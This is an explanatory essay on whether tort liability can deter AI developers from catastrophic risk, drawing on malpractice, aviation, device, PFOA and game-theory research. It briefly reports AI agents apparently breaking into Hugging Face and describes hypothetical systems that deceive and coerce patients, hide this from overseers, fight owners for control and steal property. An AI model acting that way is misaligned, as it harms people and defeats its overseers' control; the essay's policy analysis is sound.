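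Congress passed the 1994 Act because liability seemed to be shrinking the aircraft industry. If legislatures tend to step in when an industry is in trouble, developers may least expect to pay the largest liabilities. AI companies have at least as much reason to hope for a rescue as the makers of small planes did, since many politicians consider AI strategically important. This is a guess about politics, and a government might well be less willing to help after a disaster that killed many people. But if developers make the same guess, the rule gives them less reason to be careful even before the government does anything.

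### Doctors and patients

Medicine is the field where researchers have most studied whether people become more careful when they expect to be liable, and one of the cleanest tests comes from the American military.

Active-duty service members can't sue for malpractice over care from military doctors on a base. Retirees and family members can, as can anyone treated at a civilian hospital under contract with the military. In *Defensive Medicine* (2019), Frakes and Gruber used these differences to estimate how doctors behave when they face no liability. They had records of nearly 12 million people from 2003 to 2013, according to NBER's *Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued* (2018), and focused on hospital inpatients.

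Hospitals on and off the base differ in ways other than immunity, so Frakes and Gruber used the patients who could sue in both places to measure those other differences, then subtracted them from the gap between active-duty patients on and off the base. They also looked at what happened when a base hospital closed and its active-duty patients moved to hospitals they could sue. Both methods gave about the same answer. Patients who couldn't sue received roughly 5% less care and had 22% less diagnostic testing.

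This is good evidence for the first half of the expectations view. Doctors treated these patients differently because the patients could have sued, even though most never would have.

Frakes and Gruber's study is much weaker evidence that liability makes people safer. They found no sign that patients who couldn't sue were more likely to die or to return to hospital, although they don't regard this as conclusive. They also warn that military doctors are more often salaried and that active-duty patients are healthier than most. Taken at face value, the result suggests that the threat of lawsuits led doctors to order a lot of tests without making patients much healthier. AI developers could similarly run more evaluations and keep better records without making their systems any less dangerous.

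*The deterrent effect of tort law* (Zabinski and Black, 2022) looked directly at injuries. It examined caps on damages for non-economic losses such as pain and suffering. A cap reduces what doctors and hospitals can expect to pay for carelessness, so it should make them less careful. According to Nora Freeman Engstrom's 2015 review in Jotwell, an online law journal, an early draft compared five states that introduced caps between 2003 and 2005 with 26 states that didn't. It found that preventable injuries in hospital rose by 10% to 15% after the caps. The increase was gradual and didn't show up in deaths. Zabinski and Black relied on billing records, which miss some injuries, and they accepted that something else might have changed in those five states.

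Frakes and Jena (2016), in *Does medical malpractice law improve health care quality*, found no deterioration in care after states capped malpractice damages, but did find signs that care improved when states began to hold doctors to a higher clinical standard. If that's right, doctors respond more to a clear standard of care than to the amount of money at stake. That would be a problem for AI liability, because reasonable safety practice isn't settled and the case for strict liability is partly that nobody has to define it.

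*Malpractice Liability and Health Care Quality* (Mello, Frakes and colleagues, 2020), the broadest review of the research, covered 37 studies and concluded that greater malpractice liability, at least in its current form, wasn't associated with better care. Of the 12 studies that used measures such as safety indicators or patient satisfaction, seven found no link with liability and five found one in some of their analyses.

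*Malpractice Liability and Quality of Care* (2020), an editorial in the same issue of the journal, gives a reason not to treat this finding as conclusive. Some of the studies measured small changes in state law, but doctors' understanding of the law is patchy and doesn't reflect their actual legal risk. Combining these studies with the others may have pushed the overall result towards zero. This fits the expectations view well. Doctors can't respond to a change in the law that they haven't noticed, so a study may find no effect because liability doesn't deter, or only because the doctors didn't know about the reform.

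Doctors also have unusually little reason to expect to pay. In her review, Engstrom writes that only about 2% of patients injured by negligence sue, and that one in six valid claims results in no payment. So fewer than 2% of negligent injuries lead to any payment, and an insurer usually covers it. A developer with the same chance of paying would value the $40m testing at less than $2m.

The threat of liability might influence AI developers more than doctors, because many lawyers would want to bring claims over a $10bn disaster and large developers employ people to read new statutes. But doctors see injured patients fairly often, while a developer estimating the chance of a first catastrophe has no past cases to learn from. Its expectations could therefore be less accurate than a doctor's, even if it understands the law perfectly.

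Research on car accidents hasn't settled the question either. Some places replaced much of the liability for car accidents with no-fault insurance, which should have made drivers less careful. Engstrom counts nearly a dozen attempts to find out whether it did. She reports that some researchers found a marked rise in road deaths after New Zealand and Quebec made the change, while others found no effect in American states. Drivers also have a reason to be careful whatever the law is, because they can die in the accidents they cause. AI developers have a strong reason of this kind only if they believe in disasters that would harm them too.

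### Pilots and old planes

The 1994 aircraft law gave Helland and Tabarrok an unusual chance to study the behaviour of manufacturers separately from that of the people who fly and maintain planes. When a plane turned 18, its manufacturer stopped being liable for it, but had already made its main safety decisions when it designed and built the plane. Any sudden change in accidents therefore had to come mostly from the people who flew and maintained the plane.

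Helland and Tabarrok estimated that the end of liability reduced the chance of an accident by about 11%, from roughly 0.74% a year to 0.66%. Tabarrok's *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (Marginal Revolution, 2013) gives a figure of 13.6%, from the published version of the paper. Their other tests mostly support the estimate. They found almost the same drop among planes that turned 18 in the years after the Act, and no drop when they ran the analysis as if Congress had passed it in 1987. A narrower comparison of planes aged 17 and 19 also showed a drop, but it wasn't statistically significant.

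Their explanation is that owners and pilots became more careful once they could no longer expect compensation from the manufacturer. Owners and pilots flew the older planes much less at night, and about 5% fewer planes of a given model stayed in active use. Pilots were also more likely to wear seat belts and file flight plans. It's a little surprising that losing the prospect of compensation made people more careful when their own lives were already at risk.

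Removing a liability rule made flying safer in this case, which is the opposite of what simple deterrence theory predicts. But the result also supports the expectations view, because people changed their behaviour before any accident, when their prospects of a payout changed. The rule influenced potential victims rather than the manufacturer.

The closest parallel in AI is a business that runs an AI agent and may supervise it less closely if it expects the developer to pay for any losses. The parallel is weaker for strangers, such as a hospital attacked by someone using AI. The hospital can improve its own computer security, but it can't control which model an attacker uses or how carefully it was tested.

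The study can't show whether liability made the manufacturers careful. That would require knowing whether they built less safe planes after 1994, when they knew that claims would end after 18 years. For manufacturers, Helland and Tabarrok report only on production. Cessna and Beech, which had stopped making small planes because of liability, resumed soon after the Act.

### Medical devices

Research on medical devices comes closer to the AI case because device companies design new technology. Galasso and Luo's 2024 working paper covers 45 leading American device firms between 1995 and 2020. When a firm faced a mass lawsuit over a type of device, it became about 40% less likely to apply for approval of a new product of that type in a given year. The slowdown lasted as long as the lawsuit, about seven years on average. The slowdown didn't spread to the firm's other products, and the firm didn't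 file fewer patents.

The newer devices also seem to have been safer. Devices that firms introduced during a lawsuit had fewer reports of deaths and injuries, and those introduced afterwards had fewer still. The firms also filed more safety-related patents during the lawsuit. Galasso and Luo are cautious about the injury figures because they don't know how many people used each device, and a less popular device injures fewer people even if it is no safer.

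This is weak evidence for the expectations view in one respect, because the firms changed course after patients had been hurt and had sued. But expectations still seem to have mattered. Rivals that nobody had sued also introduced fewer new products of the same type, though the drop was only half as large. Courts awarded damages in only about 8% of the cases, and the slowdown was statistically much the same whether the firm won, lost or settled, so the firms weren't simply reacting to large awards. Critics of AI liability could fairly add that a lawsuit seems to slow a company down even when the company deserves to win.

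Liability may also discourage firms from fixing their products. A redesign can help plaintiffs argue that the original product was defective, and Galasso and Luo suspect that some firms put off new designs until their lawsuits were over. An AI developer might hesitate to fix a flaw for the same reason, and even a few weeks' delay could matter in software.

Galasso and Luo cite two older studies on the effect of liability before any lawsuit. In 1993, Viscusi and Moore found that large American firms with higher liability insurance costs also spent more on research. In 2017, Galasso and Luo found that medical device patents fell in states that reduced doctors' liability, perhaps because doctors who worry less about lawsuits have less use for safer equipment. Both results suggest that expected liability doesn't always hold back innovation. But research spending and patents aren't the same as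 safety, and the 1993 result is only a correlation.

Their research on medical implants points the other way. Vitek, the leading maker of jaw implants, went bankrupt in 1990, and many of its patients sued DuPont, which had supplied the polymer. Alarmed, other suppliers began to leave the implant market. In *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*, Galasso and Luo (2019) counted patents for all implants except jaw implants and breast implants, which had been the subject of similar lawsuits. After 1990, these patents fell by 36% compared with patents for other medical devices. Galasso and Luo put the cost of the lost devices at $4.1bn a year or more, without subtracting the benefit of fewer faulty implants. In 1998 Congress exempted suppliers that played no part in designing or making the implants, and patenting gradually recovered four to five years later.

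Galasso and Luo think the same thing could happen in AI and robotics. If a frontier developer stopped selling its model to medical start-ups before they had caused any harm, it would be changing its behaviour as the expectations view predicts, but we would learn little about whether it had made the model safer.

DuPont and others sold materials to implant makers throughout the 1970s and 1980s, relying on a warning that testing the implants wasn't the suppliers' job. They became alarmed in 1990 because of a bankruptcy and a wave of lawsuits, not a new statute. AI developers may also pay little attention to a liability rule until one of them faces a claim large enough to frighten the rest. The others would still have time to become more careful if that claim followed a modest accident, but it would be too late if it followed the catastrophe that the rule was meant to prevent.

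## How does the timing of harm change the incentive?

In the running example, the developer pays as soon as the disaster happens. Real defendants pay later, after up to three delays:

- Between the safety decision and the harm, a flawed system is in use but hasn't hurt anyone yet.
- Between the harm and its discovery, people are suffering but don't know it, or don't know who is responsible.
- Between discovery and payment, the victims are going through the courts.

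Damages count for less in a developer's decision about how careful to be if it would pay them later. The delay can come before the injury, as when a faulty robot runs for years before it hurts someone, who then knows at once. It can also come between the harm and its discovery, since a toxic chemical might start to do damage within days and stay unnoticed for decades.

### The price of eight years

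Suppose the developer would have to pay eight years after deciding whether to do the $40m of extra testing. The testing still cuts its expected liability by $100m, but the cost is due today and the saving is eight years away. If the company can earn 15% a year on its money elsewhere, $33m today would grow to $100m in that time. So it values the saving at

$100m ÷ 1.15⁸ ≈ $33m

and refuses the testing.

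Society also gives later harm somewhat less weight, but it has no reason to discount at the rate of return that a technology company expects. At a social discount rate of 3%, preventing $100m of expected harm eight years from now is worth $79m today, so the testing is still worthwhile for society.

| Years until payment | Worth to the developer at 15% | Worth to society at 3% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100m | $100m |
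| 4 | $57m | $89m |
| 8 | $33m | $79m |
| 16 | $11m | $62m |
| 25 | $3m | $48m |

The developer stops testing once the payment is more than about six and a half years away. For society, the figure is 31 years.

The last column assumes that the harm happens on the day of payment. If the harm came in year two and the payment in year eight, society would value the testing at $94m, while the developer would still value it at $33m. So slow discovery and slow courts weaken the developer's incentive to test without reducing the value of testing to society.

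The company may also fail before anyone can collect. If it sees only a 60% chance of surviving to pay, the $33m shrinks to about $20m. (This counts the same risk twice if the company chose 15% partly because it might fail.)

These results depend heavily on the 15% discount rate. A developer with plenty of cash and no better use for it might use 4%, value the saving at $73m and do the testing. A start-up that is short of money might use a rate well above 15%.

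Delay, like optimism, makes the rule look cheaper to the developer and weakens the incentive to be careful. At a 15% discount rate, the present value of the developer's expected liability without testing falls from $200m to $65m.

### DuPont and the incinerator

DuPont, the chemical company that supplied the polymer for jaw implants, faced a similar choice in 1984. It used a chemical called PFOA to make Teflon, and people inside the company already knew that PFOA was toxic, built up in human blood and didn't break down. That year they learned that it had entered nearby communities' water supplies. *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?* (Shapira and Zingales, 2026) reconstructs the decision from internal documents. An incinerator to reduce the emissions would have cost $1m to build and $1m a year to run, or about $19m in 1984 terms. DuPont doubled production without building it. Shapira and Zingales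 estimate the resulting health costs at $369m, using deliberately conservative assumptions.

The payments they could put a figure on came to about $1.1bn, almost all of it in 2005 and 2017. They discount these at 9.8%, the rate on safe investments in 1984, and arrive at about $100m. On money alone, then, the incinerator was worth building only if the managers saw at least a 19% chance of having to pay. If the payments had come ten years sooner, they would have been worth $255m, and a 7.4% chance would have been enough. (Interest rates were unusually high in 1984. At 4%, the actual payments would have been worth nearly $400m.)

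Shapira and Zingales can't confirm what chance the managers had in mind, but they doubt it was as high as 19%. They point out that the victims needed several strokes of luck. A lawyer who normally defended chemical companies took their side because of a family connection. DuPont's own lawyers wrote indiscreet emails without realising that a court could obtain them. A West Virginia court had just begun to let people claim the cost of medical monitoring before they fell ill. The victims' lawyers also spent settlement money on a health study of 65,000 people, which led to much larger claims.

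This argument is weaker than it looks because, although each way of getting caught seems unlikely in advance, DuPont would have had to escape all of them. The enforcement record is better evidence. In 1991, the US Environmental Protection Agency offered chemical companies a partial amnesty for risks they had failed to report. They sent in 11,000 reports, four times as many as in the previous 15 years combined. Companies that expected the agency to catch them would presumably have reported sooner.

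DuPont also tried to hide the harm. A company lawyer ran workshops on what not to write down, and executives who received one memo had to return their numbered copies for shredding. In 1991 DuPont's scientists asked for money to study the effects of exposure, and the executives decided to "do the study after we are sued". Liability could similarly lead an AI developer to avoid a safety test, and so learn less about its own system, because the results might one day appear in court.

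After information about PFOA began to come out, it took about another 16 years to reach the largest settlement. Ordinary legal process took up some of that time, but Shapira and Zingales also describe repeated motions and appeals, and requests to wait for the company's own investigation. A defendant that delays a settlement can use its money for longer.

Courts can remove this advantage by adding *prejudgment interest*, interest on the damages for the time before the judgment. Suppose again that harm occurs in year two and the developer pays in year eight. With six years of compound interest at 3%, the testing is worth $39m to the developer, slightly less than it costs. At 8%, it's worth $52m, so the developer does the testing. Shapira and Zingales suggest using the interest rate at which the defendant can borrow. However, most American states cap the rate, and most courts award simple rather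 than compound interest. Even perfect prejudgment interest wouldn't cover the two years before the harm.

### Managers and companies that disappear

A company may survive for 30 years, but the people who make its decisions usually leave sooner. Shapira and Zingales found that by the time PFOA became news, the people involved in the 1980s had died, retired or gone unmentioned in the press coverage. Discussing asbestos, an economist quoted by Econlib (2004) likewise expects managers to ignore the eventual cost of using a dangerous substance if it can raise profits for 20 years or more.

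Share ownership should help, because managers who own shares lose money as soon as investors expect the company to owe large damages. But investors can't price in a danger the company has kept secret, and managers may have sold their shares before investors find out.

Owners can also plan ahead to avoid liability that comes late. Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, explain that a long gap between exposure and disease gives a company many ways to avoid paying. For example, it can hand its most dangerous work to a small separate firm that will have little money when the claims arrive. Ringleb and Wiggins looked for signs of this in the small firms that entered the American economy between 1967 and 1980. Swanson and Mason (2002), in *Monitoring for latent liabilities*, describe "hit and run" firms, which intend from the start to take their profits and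 close. DuPont has since spun off its PFOA business.

Frontier developers need years of investment before they can release anything, so they aren't hit-and-run firms. A small company that retrains an open model, sells a risky service for two years and then shuts down might be one.

### Claims that arrive too late

Most legal systems also bar old claims. A limitation period usually gives victims a few years to sue after they learn of the harm, but a statute of repose can end their claim before they know they were harmed.

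A fixed time limit on claims can be harsh, as asbestos cases show. A Swiss worker, Mr Moor, was last exposed to asbestos in 1978 and sued his former employer in 2005, shortly before he died. The Swiss courts rejected his claim because the ten-year limit ran from when the harm was caused, not from when he learned of it. In *Howald Moor and Others v. Switzerland* (2014), the European Court of Human Rights ruled that such a limit kept asbestos victims from claiming their rights, since the disease can take decades to develop.

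Switzerland later raised the limit to 20 years, which still wouldn't have helped the family of another victim, Marcel Jann. Swissinfo reports that more than three decades passed between his exposure and the lawsuit, and that asbestos cancers can take 15 to 45 years or more to appear. The family won in the European Court of Human Rights' *Jann-Zwicker and Jann v. Switzerland* (2024), partly because the Swiss Federal Court had suspended their case for over four and a half years. Swissinfo's *Top Swiss court approves appeal against asbestos ruling* reports that they then had to return to a Swiss court for it to re-examine the original claim.

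The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), combines both kinds of limit for defective products, including commercial software. Victims have three years to sue from when they knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and who was liable. Regardless of what they knew, their right to compensation expires ten years after the product went on the market, or 25 years if a latent personal injury kept them from suing in time. The European Union (2024) explains in the preamble that it chose ten years because products age and safety standards rise.

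The 25-year limit applies when symptoms are slow to appear, but it doesn't seem to apply when a product first causes injury after ten years. If an AI system harms a patient in year two and the symptoms appear in year 12, the patient can still sue. If a hidden flaw first hurts someone in year 12, that person's right to sue has already expired. A substantial modification restarts the ten-year period, but ordinary software updates don't.

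A developer also escapes liability if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, though member states may remove this defence in some cases. Lawyers are still arguing over the ten-year limit. EU Law Analysis (2025) discusses whether the limit violates the right to an effective remedy when a victim's condition worsens over many years.

Longer time limits for claims matter a lot to victims but may do little to deter developers. If a developer discounts future money at 15% a year, a $100m saving 25 years away is worth only $3m when it decides on the testing. Cutting off such late claims, as Congress did for small aircraft after 18 years, would then weaken deterrence only slightly. At 4%, the same saving is worth $38m, so the cutoff would weaken deterrence much more.

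### Fast AI and slow courts

Harm from AI can come to light sooner than harm from asbestos or PFOA did. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), the attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and by 20 July, about a week after the attack ended, OpenAI had found that its own agents were probably responsible. By late summer, more than a dozen state attorneys general had asked OpenAI to preserve documents about the incident, according to Axios.

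Other harms will be harder to notice. A model that gives slightly bad medical advice to millions of people might do a lot of damage before anyone sees a pattern, and each victim would struggle to prove that the advice caused the harm.

Even if the harm is discovered immediately, a lawsuit may take so long that testing is no longer worth its cost to the developer. Axios counts a dozen lawsuits against OpenAI over deaths, mental distress and other harm allegedly linked to ChatGPT, but too few AI cases have finished to show how long they usually take. The mass lawsuits over medical devices that Galasso and Luo studied lasted about seven years on average. If an AI disaster happened on the day of release and the lawsuit took that long, the testing would be worth $38m to the developer, just under its $40m cost.

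Slow courts probably weaken a developer's incentive to be careful less than the wait for a verdict suggests. A large lawsuit can lower a company's share price and make borrowing harder years before the verdict, and the company pays legal fees from the start.

### The race to be first

Testing takes time as well as money. Suppose the extra testing takes three months, and a developer that tests loses $100m of profit if its rival skips the testing and releases first. Testing then costs the developer $40m if the rival also tests and $140m if it doesn't. Under strict liability with immediate payment, testing saves each developer $100m. So each will test if it expects the other to test, but not if it expects the other to skip the testing.

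Liability can still make AI developers more careful when they are racing each other, but only if they expect their rivals to respond to it too. A rival that the courts can't reach, or that doesn't believe in the danger, can undermine everyone else's incentive to be careful.

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, analyses a more extreme race. Two players compete to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do all human intellectual work, and the winner takes everything. Let *V* be the value of the prize, *I* the cost of deploying, *π* the probability that the system is safe, and *D* the loss that each player suffers if it isn't. The payoffs are:

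- Going first: *πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*
- Coming second: −(1 − *π*)*D*

The player that comes second suffers the same catastrophe, so *D* is in both payoffs and does not affect which is larger. Each player prefers to go first whenever *πV* is greater than *I*, however terrible the catastrophe would be.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that deployment costs $10bn, the system has a 90% chance of being safe, and a catastrophe would cost each player $200bn. The players will race for any prize above about $11bn. But once the winner's own catastrophe losses are included, deploying pays off for the winner only if the prize exceeds $33bn. For the two players together, it pays off only if the prize exceeds $56bn.

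Only the player that deploys has to pay damages, so liability doesn't cancel out in the same way. Tan finds that a liability of twice *D*, here $400bn, would raise the threshold for racing to $56bn, the right level. This assumes the player bears the full cost when it deploys. If it expected to pay eight years later and discounted at 15% a year, the $400bn would count as $131bn, and it would race for any prize above $26bn.

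Tan wants developers to deposit money before deployment and lose it if they deploy without a safety certificate, even if no harm occurs. This solves the timing problem by making liability much more like a rule that applies before harm occurs. But Tan thinks a developer might still accept losing the money if it could gain complete strategic dominance.

The model assumes that if one developer holds back, another will go first and the catastrophe will be just as likely. If holding back would lead the rival to slow down too, or if the rival's system would be safer, *D* would no longer cancel out, and the developer would have a selfish reason to wait.

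### If money is about to matter less

Some people in AI expect it to transform the economy within a few years. A developer that believes this may not care much about damages due in eight years.

A developer may expect to be so rich by the time harm occurs that a $10bn award would hardly matter. It may also expect enormous returns from investing in AI now. If those returns are 50% a year, saving $100m in eight years is worth only $4m today. Or it may doubt that courts, or anyone at all, will be around to collect. Tan cites Growiec and Prettner, who find that higher existential risk makes people more impatient, and so less willing to invest in reducing it.

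A developer that thinks the next three years will decide who wins still cares about money now, because it needs money for chips and staff in those years more than it ever will again. A $1bn bill next year might make it lose the race. Short timelines therefore strengthen the incentive from early payments and weaken the incentive from late ones, so a modest sum due soon could do more to make the developer careful than a huge award due later.

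Investors may also disagree with the company's leaders about how much future damages matter. A pension fund that expects a fairly normal economy in ten years will still worry about damages the company might owe in year eight, and might charge more for its capital. How much this restrains a developer depends on how badly it needs the money and how much the investors know about the risk.

### Can lawmakers wait?

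If a disaster is at least eight years away, lawmakers might seem to have time to wait five years, learn more about the technology and write a better law. Economists have long recognised that waiting has value when a decision is costly, uncertain and hard to reverse, because new information may show that the decision would be a mistake.

Whether the reply works depends on when developers have to take the precaution. Suppose a legislature is considering whether to make the $40m testing compulsory. It thinks there is a 75% chance that the risk of the $10bn disaster is 2%, and a 25% chance that it is only 0.02%. It will learn which is true in year five, and any disaster would come in year eight. At the 3% social rate, the expected gains are:

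| Policy | Testing still works in year five | Testing works only before release |
|---|---|---|
| Require testing now | $19m | $19m |
| Wait, then require it if the risk is high | $33m | $0 |

Waiting is better in the first case because the legislature avoids paying for useless testing and delays the cost of useful testing. Waiting fails in the second case because by the time the legislature knows what to do, it is too late to act.

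Developers can delay some AI precautions. For example, they can add a filter years after release, unless people have already downloaded the model. But securing a model against theft is no use after someone has stolen it, and research that takes five years to produce a safety method has to start long before anyone needs it.

Shapira and Zingales make a similar distinction for chemicals. Unless there is evidence of harm, they would let companies sell chemicals that break down, but they would require proof of safety for those that persist, because later laws can't undo the damage. They acknowledge that this is "easier said than done", since Europe's stricter approach hasn't yet controlled persistent chemicals effectively.

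Later laws also tend to spare products already in use. Congress's 1976 law on toxic chemicals left existing ones, including PFOA, largely alone unless regulators had evidence of a substantial risk. Congress didn't require the regulator to assess old chemicals systematically until 2016, three years after DuPont had stopped emitting PFOA. The European Union's new directive will apply only to products marketed after 8 December 2026, and earlier ones will stay under the old rules. If developers expect the same treatment for AI, the prospect of a future law gives them a reason to release sooner.

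Waiting also assumes that lawmakers will learn about the danger in time, perhaps from smaller accidents. But DuPont knew for decades that PFOA was toxic while the public knew almost nothing.

Lawmakers have a stronger case for delaying compulsory testing than for delaying liability, because a liability law passed today doesn't force a developer to test today. If the testing can wait until year five, the disaster will be only three years away by then, and the saving will be worth $66m to the developer even at a 15% discount rate. The developer will test then if the risk has turned out to be high and skip the testing if it is low, so lawmakers gain little by waiting. But if the testing works only before release, the saving is worth just $33m to the same developer when it has to decide, and even an early liability law won't persuade it to test unless it faces some of the cost sooner.

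## What if the harm is too large for anyone to pay or sue?

So far, the developer in the running example could pay for a $10bn disaster. Suppose instead that everything it owns is worth $3bn. Under strict liability, a court can still order it to pay $10bn, but the victims can collect only $3bn. Halving the 2% chance of disaster now reduces the developer's expected loss by 1% of $3bn, or $30m. The extra testing costs $40m, so the developer refuses to do it, even if it knows the true risk, expects to lose in court and would have to pay at once.

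This developer is judgment-proof. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, explains that someone with $30,000 treats an accident that would lead to a $100,000 judgment just like one that would lead to a $30,000 judgment. In the precaution model, the developer no longer minimises *x + p(x)H*. It minimises

*x + p(x)y*

where *y* is what it can pay. The size of the harm no longer matters to its decision once *H* is larger than *y*. The $3bn developer would value the testing at $30m whether the disaster cost $10bn or $10tn. Weil makes the same point in Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It*: a company that is already bankrupt has no financial reason to care about doing even more harm.

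Shavell adds that such firms do too many risky things. His example is an electricity company with $100m in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions of dollars in losses. The developer has the same incentive if a release would earn it $100m and benefit nobody else. If it skips the testing, it expects to pay 2% of $3bn, or $60m. It therefore releases the system and expects to keep $40m, even though the release leaves the world an expected $100m worse off.

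Raising damages doesn't help when a developer already can't pay what it owes. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan's *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures* distinguishes injurers who can't pay from injurers who escape being sued, two problems that economists had often treated as one. Shavell's multiplier, which raises damages to offset the chance of escaping suit, works for the second group. But a developer worth $3bn that owes $40bn will pay only $3bn, even if the damages are multiplied.

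The effect also seems to occur in practice. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) reports that studies of environmental liability found strong evidence of it. Whether it applies to a large AI developer depends on the size of the disaster. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Gil Friedman, 2025) cites estimates that Hurricane Katrina caused $125bn of damage and that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States $16tn. The richest technology companies could perhaps pay for damage on the scale of Katrina, but none could pay for a pandemic. A developer's market value may also overstate what victims could collect, because much of it consists of expected future profits, which might disappear after a disaster.

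### Does negligence work better?

Under a negligence rule, the $3bn developer does the testing, because spending $40m on it removes an expected liability of $60m. Shavell shows that injurers generally start taking proper care at a lower level of wealth under negligence than under strict liability, because proper care removes the whole liability under negligence but only makes it less likely under strict liability. In the example, a developer needs $4bn in assets before the testing is worthwhile under strict liability, but only $2bn under negligence.

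Under negligence, the developer still goes ahead with the harmful release, but it tests the system first, so the world loses $40m instead of $100m. This reverses the earlier result, in which a solvent developer cancels the release under strict liability.

In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan (2026), one of the three critics Weil answered in 2024, uses this argument against strict liability for catastrophic AI harm. In one example, a developer with $5bn in assets can choose among three safety regimes to reduce a 2% chance of $200bn in harm. The last two columns of the table below follow from his numbers.

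| Safety regime | Cost | Chance of harm | Developer's expected cost if it is liable | Society's expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $100m | $4bn |
| Basic | $10m | 1% | $60m | $2.01bn |
| Advanced | $50m | 0.5% | $75m | $1.05bn |
| Comprehensive | $200m | 0.1% | $205m | $400m |

Under strict liability, the developer chooses the basic regime, although the comprehensive one is best for society. If a court instead counts anything less than the advanced regime as negligent, the developer adopts the advanced regime, because it costs $50m with no liability, compared with $60m for doing less.

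If the court demands the comprehensive regime, however, the developer goes back to the basic one, because complying would cost $200m and being negligent costs only $60m. Ramakrishnan thinks negligence gives the developer a significant incentive to adopt both of the stronger regimes, depending on how closely courts track the reduction in risk. That seems right for the advanced regime but not for the comprehensive one. This developer's expected damages can never exceed 2% of $5bn, or $100m, so damages alone can't justify spending $200m under any liability rule. A court would get more safety here by requiring only the advanced regime.

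Companies may fear bankruptcy more than these averages suggest. Ramakrishnan points out that under negligence, a company's lawyers can tell its leaders that good safety practice might save the company. They can't make that argument under strict liability. It might persuade managers even when the calculations don't support it.

### Making someone else pay

Courts or legislatures could also hold someone with more money liable. Shavell discusses making a parent company liable for its subsidiary, which works if the parent is rich and can control the subsidiary's actions. He also mentions prison, which can deter people who have little money to lose.

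Gil Friedman proposes making the other frontier developers pay whatever the responsible one can't. Each would contribute according to how risky it is, estimated from things like its computing power and revenue. In the running example, the others would owe $7bn after the disaster, so the $3bn developer's testing would be worth $70m to them. They would gain by paying the missing $10m, or by insisting on the testing in a safety agreement. But they would have to know about the risk and cooperate with a rival, and several would probably hope another company would pay.

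Pooling would also fall far short of covering the cost of a pandemic. Weil, commenting on his post *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* (Weil, 2024), estimates that making several companies jointly liable for the same harm would increase the most that victims could collect by less than a factor of ten.

If an AI caused human extinction, no one would be left to sue, hear the case or pay, so a selfish developer expects to pay no damages for causing it. Weil also applies this reasoning to disasters that leave people alive but destroy the legal system. A developer has other reasons to avoid killing everyone, including its own staff, but liability after the event can't add to them, so any payment for the risk has to come before the disaster.

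### Damages for a near miss

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil (2024) proposes making the developer pay after a smaller accident. If the accident was a near miss, the court would award punitive damages for the risk of the catastrophe. This would shift the expected liability for a catastrophe to cases where the victims can actually collect.

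He imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It has trouble recruiting patients honestly, so it deceives and coerces them, and hides this from the people in charge. The drug makes the patients ill and they sue. The developer presumably released the system believing it was safe, and probably couldn't have known that it would fail in this fairly limited way instead of hiding its behaviour until it could do much more damage.

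Weil works through the damages as follows:

1. One hundred patients each suffer $100,000 of harm, so compensatory damages come to $10m.
2. The jury finds that releasing the system created a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe with average harm of $1tn.
3. The expected harm from that risk is 0.2% of $1tn, or $2bn.
4. The court divides the $2bn among the patients, so each receives $20m in punitive damages as well as the $100,000.

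The developer pays $2.01bn in total. Almost all of it is for a catastrophe that didn't happen. This is intentional, because the developer couldn't have paid for the catastrophe if it had happened.

A developer with $3bn could pay this bill. But the method works only if the developer can pay for the *expected* harm, and for extinction that requires a very small probability. American regulators value a life at about $10m. At that price, the lives of 8 billion people are worth $80,000tn, and a one-in-a-million risk of killing them all has an expected cost of $80bn. Near-miss damages can therefore price extinction risks that a company might take because it considers them negligible. But a 1% risk has an expected cost of $800tn, which no company could pay, so a company that took that risk would be as judgment-proof after a near miss as after the catastrophe.

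Under the plan, patients would also receive 200 times what they lost. Weil suggests that legislators could send part of the punitive damages to an AI safety fund. Robin Hanson's similar proposal would also give much of the money to a wider group than the victims. The developer's incentive is the same whoever receives the money, but smaller payouts to claimants might discourage baseless lawsuits.

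### Two formulas

A single system may cause several kinds of small harm, some of them more closely related to the catastrophe than others. In Weil (2024), in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, the punitive damages for one claimant are

*S = N × (C*ₚ */ C*ₜ*) × (E*ₚ */ E*ₐ*)*

- *N* is the expected harm from catastrophes too large to compensate, $2bn in the clinical trial.
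- *C*ₚ is the claimant's own compensatory damages, and *C*ₜ is the total harm of the payable kind that the developer should expect its conduct to cause.
- *E*ₚ measures how far precautions against the claimant's injury would also reduce the risk of catastrophe, and *E*ₐ is the average of this figure over all the payable harms.

Economists call *E*ₚ an elasticity. It is 1 if precautions that halve the claimant's expected harm also halve the risk of catastrophe, and 0.2 if they cut that risk by only 10%. Suppose a system causes equal amounts of two kinds of harm, one with an elasticity of 1 and the other with 0.2. The average is 0.6, so victims of the first kind of harm share about $1.67bn of the $2bn and victims of the second share the remaining $330m. The developer then gains most from preventing the accidents that have most in common with a catastrophe.

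Hanson's formula in *Foom Liability* asks much less of a court:

*D = (M + H) × F*ᴺ

*D* is the total damages and *H* is the harm to the victims. Lawmakers choose *M*, which is more than zero, and *F*, which is more than one. Here *N* is the number of the following eight conditions that contributed to the harm:

- The system was improving itself.
- It acted as an agent.
- It could do a wide range of tasks.
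- It deceived people intentionally.
- Its owner monitored it negligently.
- Its values changed greatly.
- It fought its owner for control of itself.
- It stole property from someone other than its owner.

Because *M* is greater than zero, a developer can owe a large sum for an accident that hurt almost nobody. Nobody has to estimate the probability of a catastrophe, which is a big advantage in court. Hanson told Weil that he wanted to limit the discretion of judges and juries.

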